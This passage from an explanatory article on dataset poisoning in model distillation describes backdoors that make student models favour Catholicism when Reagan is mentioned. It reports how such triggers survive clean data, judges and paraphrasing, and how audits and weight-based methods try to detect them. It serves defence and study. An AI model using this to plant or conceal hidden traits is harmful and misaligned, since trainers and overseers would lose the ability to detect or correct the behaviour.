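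Clean data helps less against a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues planted one that made student models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. It worked even though half of the 50,000 samples were clean, and it survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. A reader of their post suggested that this is because clean samples counteract a general preference, but samples without the trigger don't contradict a rule that applies only when the trigger appears.

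Clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that a small set of poisoned samples may fail to plant a backdoor alone but do so reliably when mixed with clean samples of the same task and format. If every sample has both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data don't show whether the trigger or something else about the task calls for that behaviour. Clean samples link the behaviour to the trigger by showing the same task without either. The effect of a sample therefore depends on the rest of the data, which a rewriter that handles samples one at a time doesn't take into account.

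### Auditing the trained model as well

Draganov and colleagues conclude that curators can't rely on defences that work only on the data, though simple filters may stop simpler attacks. They recommend also auditing the trained model by questioning it or examining its internal activity for signs of a planted behaviour. They argue that a trait may be spread too thinly over thousands of samples for anyone to find, but it must show up in the model's behaviour to have any effect.

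Their own audits only partly support this. They put direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, to a model trained to favour Reagan, and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged something odd in every test of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean one. Petri, an automated tool that holds longer conversations with a model, barely distinguished the two. All the audits had trouble with the backdoored model.

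More recent methods examine the model's internals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, from October 2026, describes one that doesn't require the auditor to know what to look for. The auditor takes several datasets produced by the same teacher, computes how each would change the student's weights, and estimates the part of the change that is consistent across datasets. Exaggerating that part makes the hidden trait appear in the student's replies in unrelated conversations, where the auditor can read it. Subtracting the right amount of it removes the trait. A curator with only one dataset from a teacher would first have to obtain more.

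Someone who controls the teacher can also intervene before it generates the data. *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that altering the internal components through which a teacher's trait enters its output cut the transfer by about half, but the experiment covered only one model and one pair of traits. A curator who only receives the finished text cannot use this method.

Defenders of rewriting can answer that an audit finds a backdoor only after training. Halloran and Bhatt point to earlier work in which backdoors persisted through later safety training, so a trainer who finds one may have to start again. Rewriting also doesn't require guessing the trigger, and it reduced the attacks in every set of experiments described here. Even a partial reduction may be worth the few extra minutes of computing.

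These are good reasons to rewrite, but a curator still needs an audit, because they can't tell from the rewritten text whether a trait remains. A curator who only sells data could fine-tune a small test model on it and audit that model. Phantom Transfer should often show up in such a test, because it passes between different kinds of model. Ordinary subliminal learning might not, unless the test model starts from the same weights as the teacher.
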